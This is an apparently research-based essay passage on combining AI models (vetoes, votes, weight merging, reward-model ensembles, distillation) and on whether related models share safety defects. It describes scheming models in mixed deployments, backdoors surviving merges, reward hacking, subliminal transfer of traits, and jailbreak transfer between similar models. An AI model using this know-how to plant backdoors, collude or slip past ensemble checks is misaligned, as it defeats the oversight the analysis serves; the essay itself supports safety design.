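Some systems average scores instead of counting votes, so whether the sound members mask a defect can depend on how confident they are. Suppose each member estimates the probability that an action is safe, and the system allows the action if the average is above 50%. A defective member gives a dangerous action 100%. If the other two members give it 10% each, the average is 40% and the system blocks the action. If they are less sure and give it 30% each, the average is about 53% and the system allows it.

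Consensus sampling covers part of the same range for written answers. Any member can block an answer when s = 1, and the algorithm returns a random member's answer when s equals the number of members.

### The cost in false alarms

A rule that blocks more dangerous actions usually blocks more harmless ones too. Suppose each member misses 10% of dangerous actions and wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests, and all these errors are independent. A three-member veto then allows 0.1³, or 0.1%, of dangerous actions. It accepts a harmless request only if all three members do, so it refuses 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, of them.

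| Rule | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Majority vote | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Random member | 10% | 5% |
| One approval suffices | 27.1% | 0.01% |

The veto makes missed dangers recessive and false alarms dominant, while the one-approval rule does the reverse. A member whose defect makes it refuse everything would be harmless under the one-approval rule but would shut down a system that uses a veto. The majority vote makes fewer of both kinds of error than a single member, though it lets through 28 times as many dangerous actions as the veto.

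Whether the veto is worth the extra refusals depends partly on how common dangerous requests are. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a majority vote on a million requests allows 28 dangerous actions and refuses about 7,200 harmless requests. A veto allows one dangerous action and refuses about 142,500 harmless requests. The veto therefore refuses about 5,000 more harmless requests for each extra dangerous action it stops. That may be reasonable for preventing an irreversible disaster, but it is a very large number of refusals for preventing a minor nuisance.

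Shared defects weaken the case for the veto. Suppose each member misses 10% of dangerous actions, with 3 percentage points coming from a defect that all three members inherited, and the remaining misses are independent. The veto now allows 3.0% of dangerous actions and the majority vote 4.4%, so the veto has lost most of its advantage. If the false alarms are still independent, it refuses as many harmless requests as before. Correlated false alarms would reduce these refusals. If all three members wrongly refused the same 5% of requests, the veto would wrongly refuse only that 5%. A veto therefore works best when its members miss different dangers but raise the same false alarms.

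### Choosing a threshold

Economists have studied the same trade-off in firms, where people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two extreme arrangements. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, so any level can veto it. In a polyarchy, approval from any one decision maker is enough. Their 1984 working paper of the same title found the conditions that favour polyarchies more plausible than those that favour hierarchies. That conclusion may not carry over to AI safety, where allowing one dangerous action could do far more harm than refusing many harmless ones.

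Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees and worked out how large they should be and how much agreement they should require. With more members, an intermediate threshold can produce fewer errors of both kinds than a small veto. At the error rates above, a five-member committee that blocks an action when at least two members refuse allows 0.05% of dangerous actions and refuses 2.3% of harmless requests, compared with 0.1% and 14.3% for the three-member veto. Adding members while keeping the veto rule increases false refusals, and a ten-member veto refuses 40% of harmless requests.

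Under the Moore–Shannon theorem in engineering, enough components that each work at least somewhat better than nothing can be arranged into a completely reliable system. Sah (1991) points out that this requires an infinite number of components, and so an infinite cost.

Other systems have no fixed threshold and let their members discuss a question until they decide. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment with groups of four AI agents. The evidence shared by all four favored the wrong option, and only one or a few agents had the facts that favored the right one. After discussion, groups from most model families chose correctly in only 17–36% of runs, although a single agent with all the evidence was nearly always right. One model, Mythos 5, reached about 85%, for unknown reasons.

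The members of an ensemble all receive the same input, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about them. Still, it suggests that when only one member detects a danger, discussion may lead the ensemble to disregard a warning that would have been decisive under a veto rule.

### Missed danger and active harm

The rules above are for systems in which members only give judgements and nothing happens until the system has combined them. If one member fails to notice a danger, the warning it should have given is missing, but another member can supply it. Some defects instead lead a model to do something harmful. If a member can send messages, change files or spend money by itself, it can cause harm before any vote, and the sound members do not undo that harm.

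Genetics has a similar division. A working copy of a gene can often make up for a loss-of-function mutation, but many dominant mutations create a product that does damage. It may be active at the wrong time or interfere with the product of the working copy. Some proteins, for example, work only in pairs. If half the molecules of such a protein are faulty and they pair at random, three-quarters of the pairs contain at least one faulty molecule. If one faulty molecule is enough to disable a pair, one bad copy of the gene removes most of the function, even though the good copy still makes normal protein.

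A program that three models write together can fail in a comparable way. If each model writes a third of the code and one plants a security hole, the whole program has a hole, however good the other two parts are. If instead one model writes the program and the other two must both approve it before anyone runs it, the hole causes harm only if both reviewers miss it. The same hole is therefore dominant in the first arrangement, while either reviewer can mask it in the second.

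This strongly supports the third position, but it also shows that the position assumes designers can make every harmful act pass through the combination rule and the other members can recognise the harm. The members may miss a hidden message or a well-planted security hole.

### When a mixture of models is safer

The 2025 essay *The Case for Mixed Deployment* applies similar reasoning to models that may be scheming, meaning that they pursue their own aims while appearing to cooperate. In its scenario, a developer has many models, none of them fully trusted, and can run either many copies of the most trusted one or a mixture. With copies of one model, either all of them scheme or none do. A mixture makes both outcomes less likely and raises the chance that only some of the models scheme.

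Whether mixing models is safer depends on how danger grows with the share of models that scheme. If danger rises faster than the share (a convex function), most of the danger comes from cases where nearly all the models scheme, and mixing helps by making those cases rarer. If danger rises more slowly than the share (a concave function), a few scheming models are almost as dangerous as many, so mixing increases the danger.

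The essay works through an example with ten types of model, one trusted and nine suspicious. There are three possible situations:

- With probability 20%, all ten types scheme.
- With probability 20%, none do.
- With probability 60%, the trusted type schemes with probability 10% and each suspicious type with probability 20%, all independently.

If a share s of the running models scheme, the probability of catastrophe is s^η, where η (eta) sets the shape of the function. Running only the trusted type gives a risk of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26%, whatever the value of η. With η = 5, which makes the function strongly convex, the best mixture is about 19% trusted models and 9% of each suspicious type, and its risk is about 20%. The same mixture has a very different risk at other values of η.

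| How danger rises with the share of scheming models | Trusted type only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Much faster (η = 5) | 26% | 20% |
| In proportion (η = 1) | 26% | 31% |
| More slowly (η = 0.5) | 26% | 43% |

Almost all of the remaining 20% comes from the first situation, in which every type schemes. Mixing does not reduce that risk, but it cuts the third situation's contribution to the total risk from 6 percentage points to about 0.1. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how likely all the models are to scheme together.

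The combination rules from the earlier example are special cases of these curves. Suppose one model of each of the ten types judges a dangerous action, and models approve it only if they scheme. If any model can veto the action, it goes ahead only if all ten scheme, which has a probability of almost exactly 20%. If one approval is enough, the probability is 73%. If the group follows a randomly chosen member, the danger is proportional to the share of models that scheme. The essay's example of this linear case is a single critical decision by a randomly chosen model.

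The essay predicts that danger will be convex, because one honest model is more likely to be enough for safety than one scheming model is to be enough for catastrophe. An honest model could reveal a backdoor that others had left in a program, or show abilities that others were concealing. But one scheming model might leak secrets, sabotage research or blackmail someone without help. The essay describes these risks as the strongest objections and expresses hope that developers can reduce them in other ways. Its conclusion is a judgement about which mechanisms matter most, and it offers no measurements to support it.

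A commenter beneath the essay agrees that mixtures are useful but doubts this explanation, and compares two options. In the first, there is a 50% chance that all the models are aligned and a 50% chance that all are misaligned. In the second, an aligned model takes a random half of the actions and a misaligned model takes the rest. If a wholly misaligned deployment has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, the first option carries a 15% risk, so the mixture is better only if its risk is below 15%.

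The reply gives two reasons why the mixture's risk might be lower than 30%. The misaligned model has half as many opportunities, which the commenter thinks makes very little difference, and an aligned model may be better at catching it than a copy of itself would be. The commenter thinks the second effect is larger but is unsure whether it would halve the risk, and calls for experiments. The commenter still favours mixtures, because developers rarely face such a forced choice. They can give different models different roles, and stop using a model once evidence against it builds up.

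The essay's calculation treats schemers from several models as no less dangerous than schemers from one, although their aims might conflict and they might find it harder to coordinate. Another commenter suggests that their aims might instead be biased in the same direction and that they might collude.

The essay favours starting from one base model and varying the later stages of training, because training many base models separately would be prohibitively expensive. But these variants would share whatever the base model had already learned, which could make the first situation in the essay's example, in which all of them scheme, more likely.

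### Averaging weights instead of outputs

Developers can also combine models by merging their weights. The simplest method averages each weight in one model with the corresponding weight in another. The result is a single network, so in this respect it resembles a hybrid plant more than an ensemble does. Unlike an ensemble, it takes no more compute to run than one of its parents.

Unrelated models are useful for combining outputs, but weight averaging usually needs closely related ones. Guijt, Thierens and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data*, explain that averaging works only if the networks have the same architecture and sufficiently similar weights. Models fine-tuned from the same base model usually meet these conditions. Networks that started from different random weights often do not, and averaging them tends to produce a network that does not work at all.

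For example, suppose a network has two internal units. The first passes on an input x, the second passes on an input y, and the network subtracts the second from the first, giving x − y. Another network has the same units in the opposite order and subtracts the first from the second, so it also gives x − y. Averaging the weights produces two identical units that each pass on (x + y)/2. The output weights, +1 and −1 in one network and −1 and +1 in the other, average to zero. The merged network therefore outputs zero for every input, although both parents were correct. Averaging the parents' outputs instead would have given x − y.

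The nearest biological parallel is outbreeding depression, in which two healthy lineages have incompatible ways of doing the same job. Yun (2024), in *MeGA*, saw this collapse in image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Over 20 generations, Yun then blended the parents' weights in random proportions, added small random changes, and kept the best-scoring versions. This worked better, merging two networks with accuracies of 80.9% and 79.3% into one with 82.2%, though the method allows most of the merged network's weights to come from one parent.

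A more direct remedy is to put the units of both networks in matching order before averaging. Success is measured by the loss barrier, which is how far prediction error rises above the parents' average along the straight path between the two sets of weights. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) found the first paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2-type models. Li and Shen (2026) extended the approach to larger language models in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. For two models with a billion parameters each, matching the units lowered the barrier from 4.60 to 0.23. The barrier for the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo was much higher, for reasons that remain unclear. The method also needs models with compatible architectures and vocabularies.

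Matching makes the two networks as similar as possible, so it does little to preserve their differences. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, do almost the opposite. They reorder the units so that each network's weights barely respond to the other's internal signals, and then add the weights. In the tiny example, this would be like giving each network four units, with one using only the first two and the other only the last two. Adding the weights then gives 2(x − y), the sum of the parents' outputs.

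Ito and colleagues used this method to merge a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing, and the merged network's predictions came close to those of an ensemble that adds its members' scores. The experiments used small networks, but they suggest that a single merged model could sometimes mask defects as an ensemble does. It could still only add scores, with no equivalent of a veto.

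### What merging does to planted and unsafe behaviour

Averaging tends to dilute a behaviour that only one parent has. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this with language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each tampered model had a backdoor that made it label reviews as negative when they contained a particular kind of trigger. The table averages the results over five kinds of trigger.

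| Model | Triggered reviews that get the attacker's label |
|---|---|
| Tampered model alone | 95% |
| Tampered model averaged with one clean model | 51% |
| Five differently tampered models averaged together | 26% |
| The same five plus a clean model | 23% |
| Clean model alone | 18% |

The third row closely resembles complementation. Each of the five parents had a different backdoor, yet the merged model was only somewhat worse than a clean one. It did better than the average of one tampered and one clean model because each tampered model made up a fifth of the mixture instead of half. All the models came from the same base model, which was presumably clean.

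Dilution also depends on how strongly each parent has learned its behaviour. When Arora and colleagues trained the tampered model for three times as long as the clean one, the backdoor still worked 67% of the time after merging. When the parents have learned different tasks, the clean parents may not counteract a backdoor at all. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) describes how one contributor's backdoor can end up in a merged model that handles everyone's tasks.

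Dilution can weaken good behaviour too. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging models trained to follow instructions with their own base models. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic text fell to about the base model's level, but scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed.

A merged model can also be unsafe even when all its parents are safe, which is the reverse of complementation. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns of this and adds that the safety training of merged models may be easier to defeat. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that an attacker can cause this deliberately. Testing each parent separately is therefore not enough to show that the merged model is safe. If the models are instead kept separate and each can veto an output, the combination cannot allow an action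 that every member would refuse.

When the parent models share a safety-trained ancestor, merging them often preserves that training. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), researchers merged every pair of five models derived from one aligned base. When asked directly, the ten merged models complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test. But they also inherited the base model's weaknesses, so an attack designed for the base model tended to work on them too.

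In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) compared a defect found in only one parent with a weakness shared by all the parents. They merged one tampered image classifier with nine clean ones, all from the same base model. After merging, a simple trigger planted only in the tampered model worked on 0.2–0.3% of images, while a more elaborate version worked on 12–29%. A trigger that exploited a weakness in the base model worked on 27% of images in one dataset and 84% in another. Triggers of this kind still worked when all the merged models were clean.

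## How much does shared ancestry raise shared failure?

In the merging experiments, the triggers that exploited a weakness in the common base model were among the hardest to remove. A base model is only one kind of common ancestor. Members of an ensemble may be copies of one another, differ only in the seed of their last stage of training, or come from rival companies that trained on much the same web pages. Members generally share fewer failures the more distantly they are related, but researchers have used a different measure for almost every degree of relatedness, so the figures cannot be placed on a single scale.

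Two copies of a language model are the closest relatives, with identical weights, and give different answers only because each picks its words partly at random. Chen measured an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between answers from different models. If these correlations also held for a defect that shows on 1% of inputs, a model and its copy would both fail on 0.80% of inputs, while two different models would both fail on 0.43%.

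### Reward models and reward hacking

Language model training usually starts with pretraining, a long stage that produces a base model, followed by fine-tuning, which is shorter and more specialised. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared reward models that differed in the seed used for one stage or the other.

A reward model gives an answer a numerical score that estimates how much people would like it. Developers train it on pairs of answers for which people have said which one they prefer. The standard method assumes that

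P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means that about 88% of people would prefer A.

Developers then use the scores to improve a language model. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Both methods favour good answers, but also bad answers that the reward model scores too highly. In reward hacking, the language model starts to produce such bad answers, so the scores keep rising while the quality stalls or falls.

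A reward model that overrates some kind of answer has a hidden defect. Such answers may hardly ever occur in ordinary test data, but optimising against the reward model makes them common.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein's team pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights). They fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that agree with the source document.

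The pretraining seed fixed the starting weights. It also determined which part of a large web collection the model was trained on, because no run used the whole collection. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of new starting weights from those of new text.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often chose differently when picking the best of many answers. Given 64 summaries of the same post, two of the largest reward models picked the same winner 43% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run, and 26% if they did not. For the smallest models, the figures were 59% and 30%.

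Reward models from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate the same summaries. When one of the largest reward models picked the summary it scored highest out of 64, it scored that summary 2.2 points above an average one. The gain was 89% as large when measured by reward models from the same pretraining run, and 76% as large when measured by those from other runs. Some of the apparent improvement therefore came from quirks that reward models inherit from pretraining, which are less likely to show up when the second model comes from the same run.

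The team then built ensembles of five reward models and averaged their scores. A larger reward model compared the winning answers with those of the language model before any optimisation. The table shows how often the winning answer was better, with 64 candidates for summaries and 32 for assistant replies.

| Task and size of reward model | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
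|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant replies, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant replies, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Combining reward models with different pretraining seeds raised the win rate 1.4 to 2.6 times as much as combining models that differed only in fine-tuning seed. At the largest model size, the summary chosen by a single reward model failed to win 14.7% of the time. Combining five models with different fine-tuning seeds removed about 14% of those failures, and combining five with different pretraining seeds removed about 32%.

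The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. A second judge, a general-purpose Google model not trained on those data, also favoured the ensembles over single reward models. Its judgements confirmed the advantage of varying the pretraining seed for summaries but showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble for assistant replies.

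Reinforcement learning exposes a reward model's weaknesses more, and combining models with different pretraining seeds sometimes helped much more in that setting. With the smallest reward models and weak limits on how far training could change the language model, the judge's average score for assistant replies was −0.35 for a single reward model, 0.04 for five combined models that differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 1.22 for five with different pretraining seeds. With the largest reward models, the scores were much closer: 2.32, 2.48 and 2.55, in the same order. Today's reward models are usually far larger than any in this experiment, so the size of the benefit may differ for them.

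### Errors that every reward model shared

Even the more diverse ensembles, whose members had different pretraining seeds, did not stop reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues describe five ways in which the language model's answers still drifted far from anything in the human preference data.

About 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data were lists, but after training with the ensemble, about half were. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the post. Training for factual agreement made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

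These changes also appeared when the team trained language models with individual ensemble members, although only three of the five members increased lists to about half of all replies. On the factual task, all the reward models rewarded the same simple strategy, and neither kind of ensemble helped much.

The team also tried a stricter rule, using the lowest of the five scores, but it did not solve the problem and performed worse overall than the alternatives. This rule works much like a veto, which can block a flawed answer only if at least one member gives it a low score.

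The source of the shared errors is only partly clear. All the reward models for a task had the same architecture and learned from the same preference data. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, so the reward models may all have exaggerated a real pattern. Lists are harder to explain this way because they were equally common among preferred and rejected replies. The team suggests that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way when answers differ greatly from their training examples.

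### What averaging leaves behind

A theorem published three years later explains why adding more reward models would not have helped with these errors. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, treat each reward model as a random draw from all those that a training process could produce, much as Eckhardt and Lee treated programs. In simplified notation, reward model i gives an answer the score

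r_i = r* + b + e_i

Here r* is the score that a perfect reward model would give, b is the average error of all the reward models that the process could produce, and e_i is the error specific to model i. Averaging n reward models shrinks the typical size of the specific error by a factor of √n, to about 45% with five models and about 22% with 20, but leaves the shared error b unchanged. As more models are added, the optimised language model approaches the one that would result from using a reward model whose only error is b.

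Optimisation can turn a small shared error into a large change in behaviour. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the reply's reward and λ is the strength of a penalty for departing from the original model. Suppose that 8% of replies are lists at first, and that every reward model scores lists b points too high but otherwise scores them like other replies. Lists will make up half of all replies once the bias has multiplied their odds by 11.5, which happens when b is about 2.4λ. With λ = 0.05, the value in the experiment with lists, a bias of 0.12 points is enough.

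Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that common reinforcement learning methods fall well short of this ideal solution, and they did not test ensembles experimentally. Their theorem still matches the pattern in the T5 results, where ensembles removed some errors and left others almost unchanged.

### Different data and different base models

Training members on different data should weaken the relation further, as it did for the image classifiers that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues paired. With reward models, the stage of training at which the data differ may matter. Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset, used one to improve a language model and judged the results with the other. The two scores drifted apart during training, which revealed some overrating by the first reward model. But both reward models came from base models with the same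 pretraining data, so Eisenstein's team argues that the test may have understated the problem.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to 54 prompts about the best or worst thing ever. Some of the models were built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "friends".

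One developer had trained reward models on Gemma and Llama base models with the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest and the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the original base models and in new reward models they trained on both bases with identical data and settings.

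The differences were medium-sized, and preferring one good word to another is not a failure. But the experiment shows how similarities inherited from a shared base model can survive fine-tuning. An ensemble of Llama-based reward models would probably share a bias towards achievement, whatever their fine-tuning seeds, and averaging their scores would preserve it.

### Different makers

Models from different companies have different starting weights and at least partly different data, so they should be the most distant relatives. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies shared fewer errors than models from the same company. Gorbett and colleagues found that errors were less correlated across model families than within them, but two models from different families accepted the same false claim almost as often as two from the same family.

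Even distantly related models can make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The paper suggests that overlapping web data, similar training on human feedback, and their shared transformer architecture cause this, but it does not test these causes separately.

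These correlations exaggerate how much the models resemble each other. The paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Three forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had learned from entirely different sources. Some of the correlation therefore reflects how unpredictable the events were.

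### Inheriting from a teacher model

A model can also inherit traits from a model outside its own line of descent. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher's answers contain mistakes, the student may learn them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also acquire a trait from outputs that have no visible connection with it, which they called subliminal learning.

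In their main experiment, Cloud's team instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any that referred to the trait. A student model trained on the remaining numbers developed the same preference. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that Cloud's team found no such transfer between models with independent starting weights.

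A very simple network shows why a common starting point could matter. Suppose the network's output is the weighted sum w·x, and giving the teacher its trait shifted the teacher's weights by d. For any input x, the teacher's output then differs by d·x from that of a student with the original weights. Standard training on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights by a small multiple of (d·x)x. The component of this step along d is proportional to (d·x)², which is never negative. So whatever the inputs are about, the student never moves away from the teacher's shift and usually moves towards it.

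Real networks are more complicated, but the same reasoning holds approximately for small changes from a common starting point. A student that started from a different point may use its weights differently, so it may learn to reproduce the teacher's numbers without its preferences changing. Averaging two networks failed for a similar reason when their units were in a different order.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced much of the effect to one direction in a model's internal signals. The instruction shifts the teacher's signals in that direction, and training gives the student a similar shift. Resetting the student's signals along this direction removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. The shift did not carry over well between models. Moving OLMo's signals along its own version of the direction made OLMo worse at predicting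 the numbers a Qwen teacher had written.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. This suggests that accidental connections in the weights carry part of the signal, and closely related models are the most likely to share these connections.

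*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that subliminal learning can transfer backdoors and an ability to count letters, not only preferences for animals. In one set-up, training a student on a more capable teacher's unrelated answers raised the student's letter-counting accuracy by 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8%.

A student may also acquire a trait close to the teacher's instead of the same one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers various favourite colours, animals and cities, and always used a student from the same base model. In 75% of 900 tests, training increased the student's preference for some other option more than for the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could strengthen the student's preference for green more than for emerald. A check for the teacher's exact defect could therefore miss a related one in the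 student.

### Does the teacher have to be a relative?

Later experiments have given conflicting results on how far subliminal learning depends on shared ancestry. In *Beyond Owls*, a student with a different base model scored about the same as a control on letter counting (9.5% and 9.3%), although direct training raised its score to 80.9%. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports weak transfer between model families. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats, a Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, while a Qwen student did so in 57–80%. Each result came from a single seed. The same paper cites work in which ordinary text carried traits between families more readily than numbers did.

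*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the network, and vanishes when training updates all the weights. But Tang and colleagues observed transfer in a small model with all the weights updated, so LoRA does not seem to be necessary.

Tang and colleagues also separated the parts of ancestry that earlier work had treated together, starting weights and training data. They used two families of small research models, Pythia and OLMo, in which these vary independently. "Different data" means the same texts in a different order in the Pythia comparisons, and a different collection of texts in the OLMo comparisons.

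For every student that learned from a teacher with a favourite animal, they trained a control student on numbers from a model without one. They counted a run as showing transfer if the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control did. By chance, this would rarely happen in more than about 2–6% of runs. For runs that showed transfer, they also recorded how far the student's probability exceeded that of its matched control.

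| Teacher and student | Pythia: runs with transfer | Pythia: median increase, in points | OLMo: runs with transfer | OLMo: median increase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different starting weights, same data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer was strongest by far when the teacher and student came from the same model, but it was more common than chance in every row. It occurred between Pythia and OLMo in 14% of runs. A common starting point therefore makes transfer much easier but is not required.

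The table does not establish which part of the ancestry matters more. In Pythia, shared starting weights seemed more important than shared data order, while in OLMo, shared texts seemed slightly more important than shared starting weights. The medians exclude runs that failed the test, so they overstate the typical effect among distant relatives. But a few unrelated pairs showed large effects, including an increase of 61 points in Pythia.

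These figures measure the transfer of a trait from teacher to student, not how often the two fail on the same inputs, so a transfer rate of 19% does not mean an error correlation of 0.19. They relate to ensembles indirectly. If a harmful trait passes from one teacher to several students, those students may all show it, and a vote among them may not mask it.

Shared ancestry mattered less in a form of distillation that gives the student more information, in which the student writes some text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for every possible next token. With teachers that favoured bears, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher had a larger effect than a teacher made from the student's own base model. Much of this transfer is easy to explain, because the training signal included the teacher's probabilities for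 animal names. In one test, removing those names from the signal sharply reduced the transfer. Some remained between copies of one model, but almost none remained in one direction between two Pythia models of different sizes.

### Predicting shared errors from how models write

Records of models' ancestry are often incomplete, so it would be useful to estimate kinship from the models' outputs. *PhyloLM* (2024) does this with a method from population genetics. It treats each prompt as a gene and the possible continuations as alleles, then infers a family tree from how often pairs of models continue the same prompts in the same way.

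Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried a different measure, based on file compression. If two texts have patterns in common, a compression program can store them together in less space than it needs to store them apart. Let C(x) be the compressed size of text x, and let xy be the two texts joined together. The distance between them is

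(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two answers compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately. If they have nothing in common, they compress together to about 220 bytes, and the distance is 1. If they compress together to 170 bytes, the distance is about 0.58. Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation with the characters of each answer shuffled, and used the results to remove the effects of length and character frequency. The remainder reflects how the models arrange their text.

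They applied this to 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, then checked which pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers. After adjustment for accuracy and for similarity of meaning, the average correlation was −0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to −0.12.

The correlation was negative on all ten tests but clearly different from zero on only four. With two better measures of meaning, it weakened to −0.13 and −0.11, and the interval for the weaker figure almost reached zero. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation between pairs, so the measure is of little use for predicting any particular pair.

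It was somewhat more useful for choosing ensembles. Under a majority vote, the 200 most diverse groups of five models gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar ability (95% interval for the reduction: 0.35 to 2.17). The diverse groups also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 per 100 compared with 71.6.

PhyloLM's genetic distance compares what models write, which depends on their instructions and settings as well as their training, so it does not show how developers trained them. When Tieman and Markou calculated this distance for 30 of the models, they found no association between it and shared errors. The comparison was not ideal, because PhyloLM uses the first few characters of a continuation, which in a chat model are usually the opening of a reply. Still, the result is similar to that of the yeast experiment, in which the genetic distance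 between two parents was only weakly related to the vigour of their hybrid.

### What a maker's name reveals

When someone chooses models for an ensemble, ancestry should include anything that could have given two models the same defect, such as a base model, web text, preference data, a training method or a teacher model. The maker's name is a rough guide to some of these, since a company is likely to reuse its own data and methods.

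The developer's name can also mislead as a guide to shared ancestry. The developer whose two reward models favoured "Love" and "Freedom" had built them on different base models, which gave them different biases. Different companies can build on the same open base model or learn from the same teacher, and outsiders may not know. This may explain the almost identical errors of the Google and Writer models in Kim's study. The 38 models in Tieman and Markou's experiment came from 20 providers, yet their answers were close in meaning. Tieman and Markou guess that the cause is similar data, architectures and training procedures, and possibly distillation between makers.

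A full training record would be a better guide than a name, though records can be wrong too. Tang and colleagues planned to use a published set of Pythia models that supposedly had different starting weights, but they found that the starting seeds were the same and had to train two new models.

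## Which safety failures do different models share?

Whether another model can mask a defect depends largely on where the defect came from. Some defects come from a base model or a dataset. Others exist because someone planted them or searched for an input that would cause harm. Because of these different origins, even a complete training record would not show which defects two models share.

### Jailbreaks

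A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) examines when a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. The study used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion weights, and applied 33 known jailbreaking methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs. Every model answered every input ten times, and an AI judge scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and useful). A jailbreak's strength against a model is the average of its ten scores, and it counts as a success if the highest score is at least 0.5.

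The team also measured how similarly two models represent text internally. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal signals about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest signals. The similarity of two models is the number of prompts on both models' lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 100 have 50 prompts in common, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

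Angell and colleagues measured transfer by how well a jailbreak's strength against one model predicted its success against another. Their score is the probability that an input that succeeds against the second model was stronger against the first than an input that fails against the second. A score of 0.5 means strength against the first model doesn't predict success against the second, and 1 means it predicts success perfectly.

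Across all 380 pairs, no two models with very similar representations had a low transfer score. Some dissimilar models also had high scores, so a second model with different representations won't necessarily resist. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion weights.

A high transfer score means that the second model's failures are concentrated among the inputs that most reliably defeat the first. The score is not an error correlation or a joint failure rate. If only 100 of the 10,329 inputs succeed against the second model, and these are the 100 strongest against the first, the score is 1 even though the second model resists 99% of the inputs.

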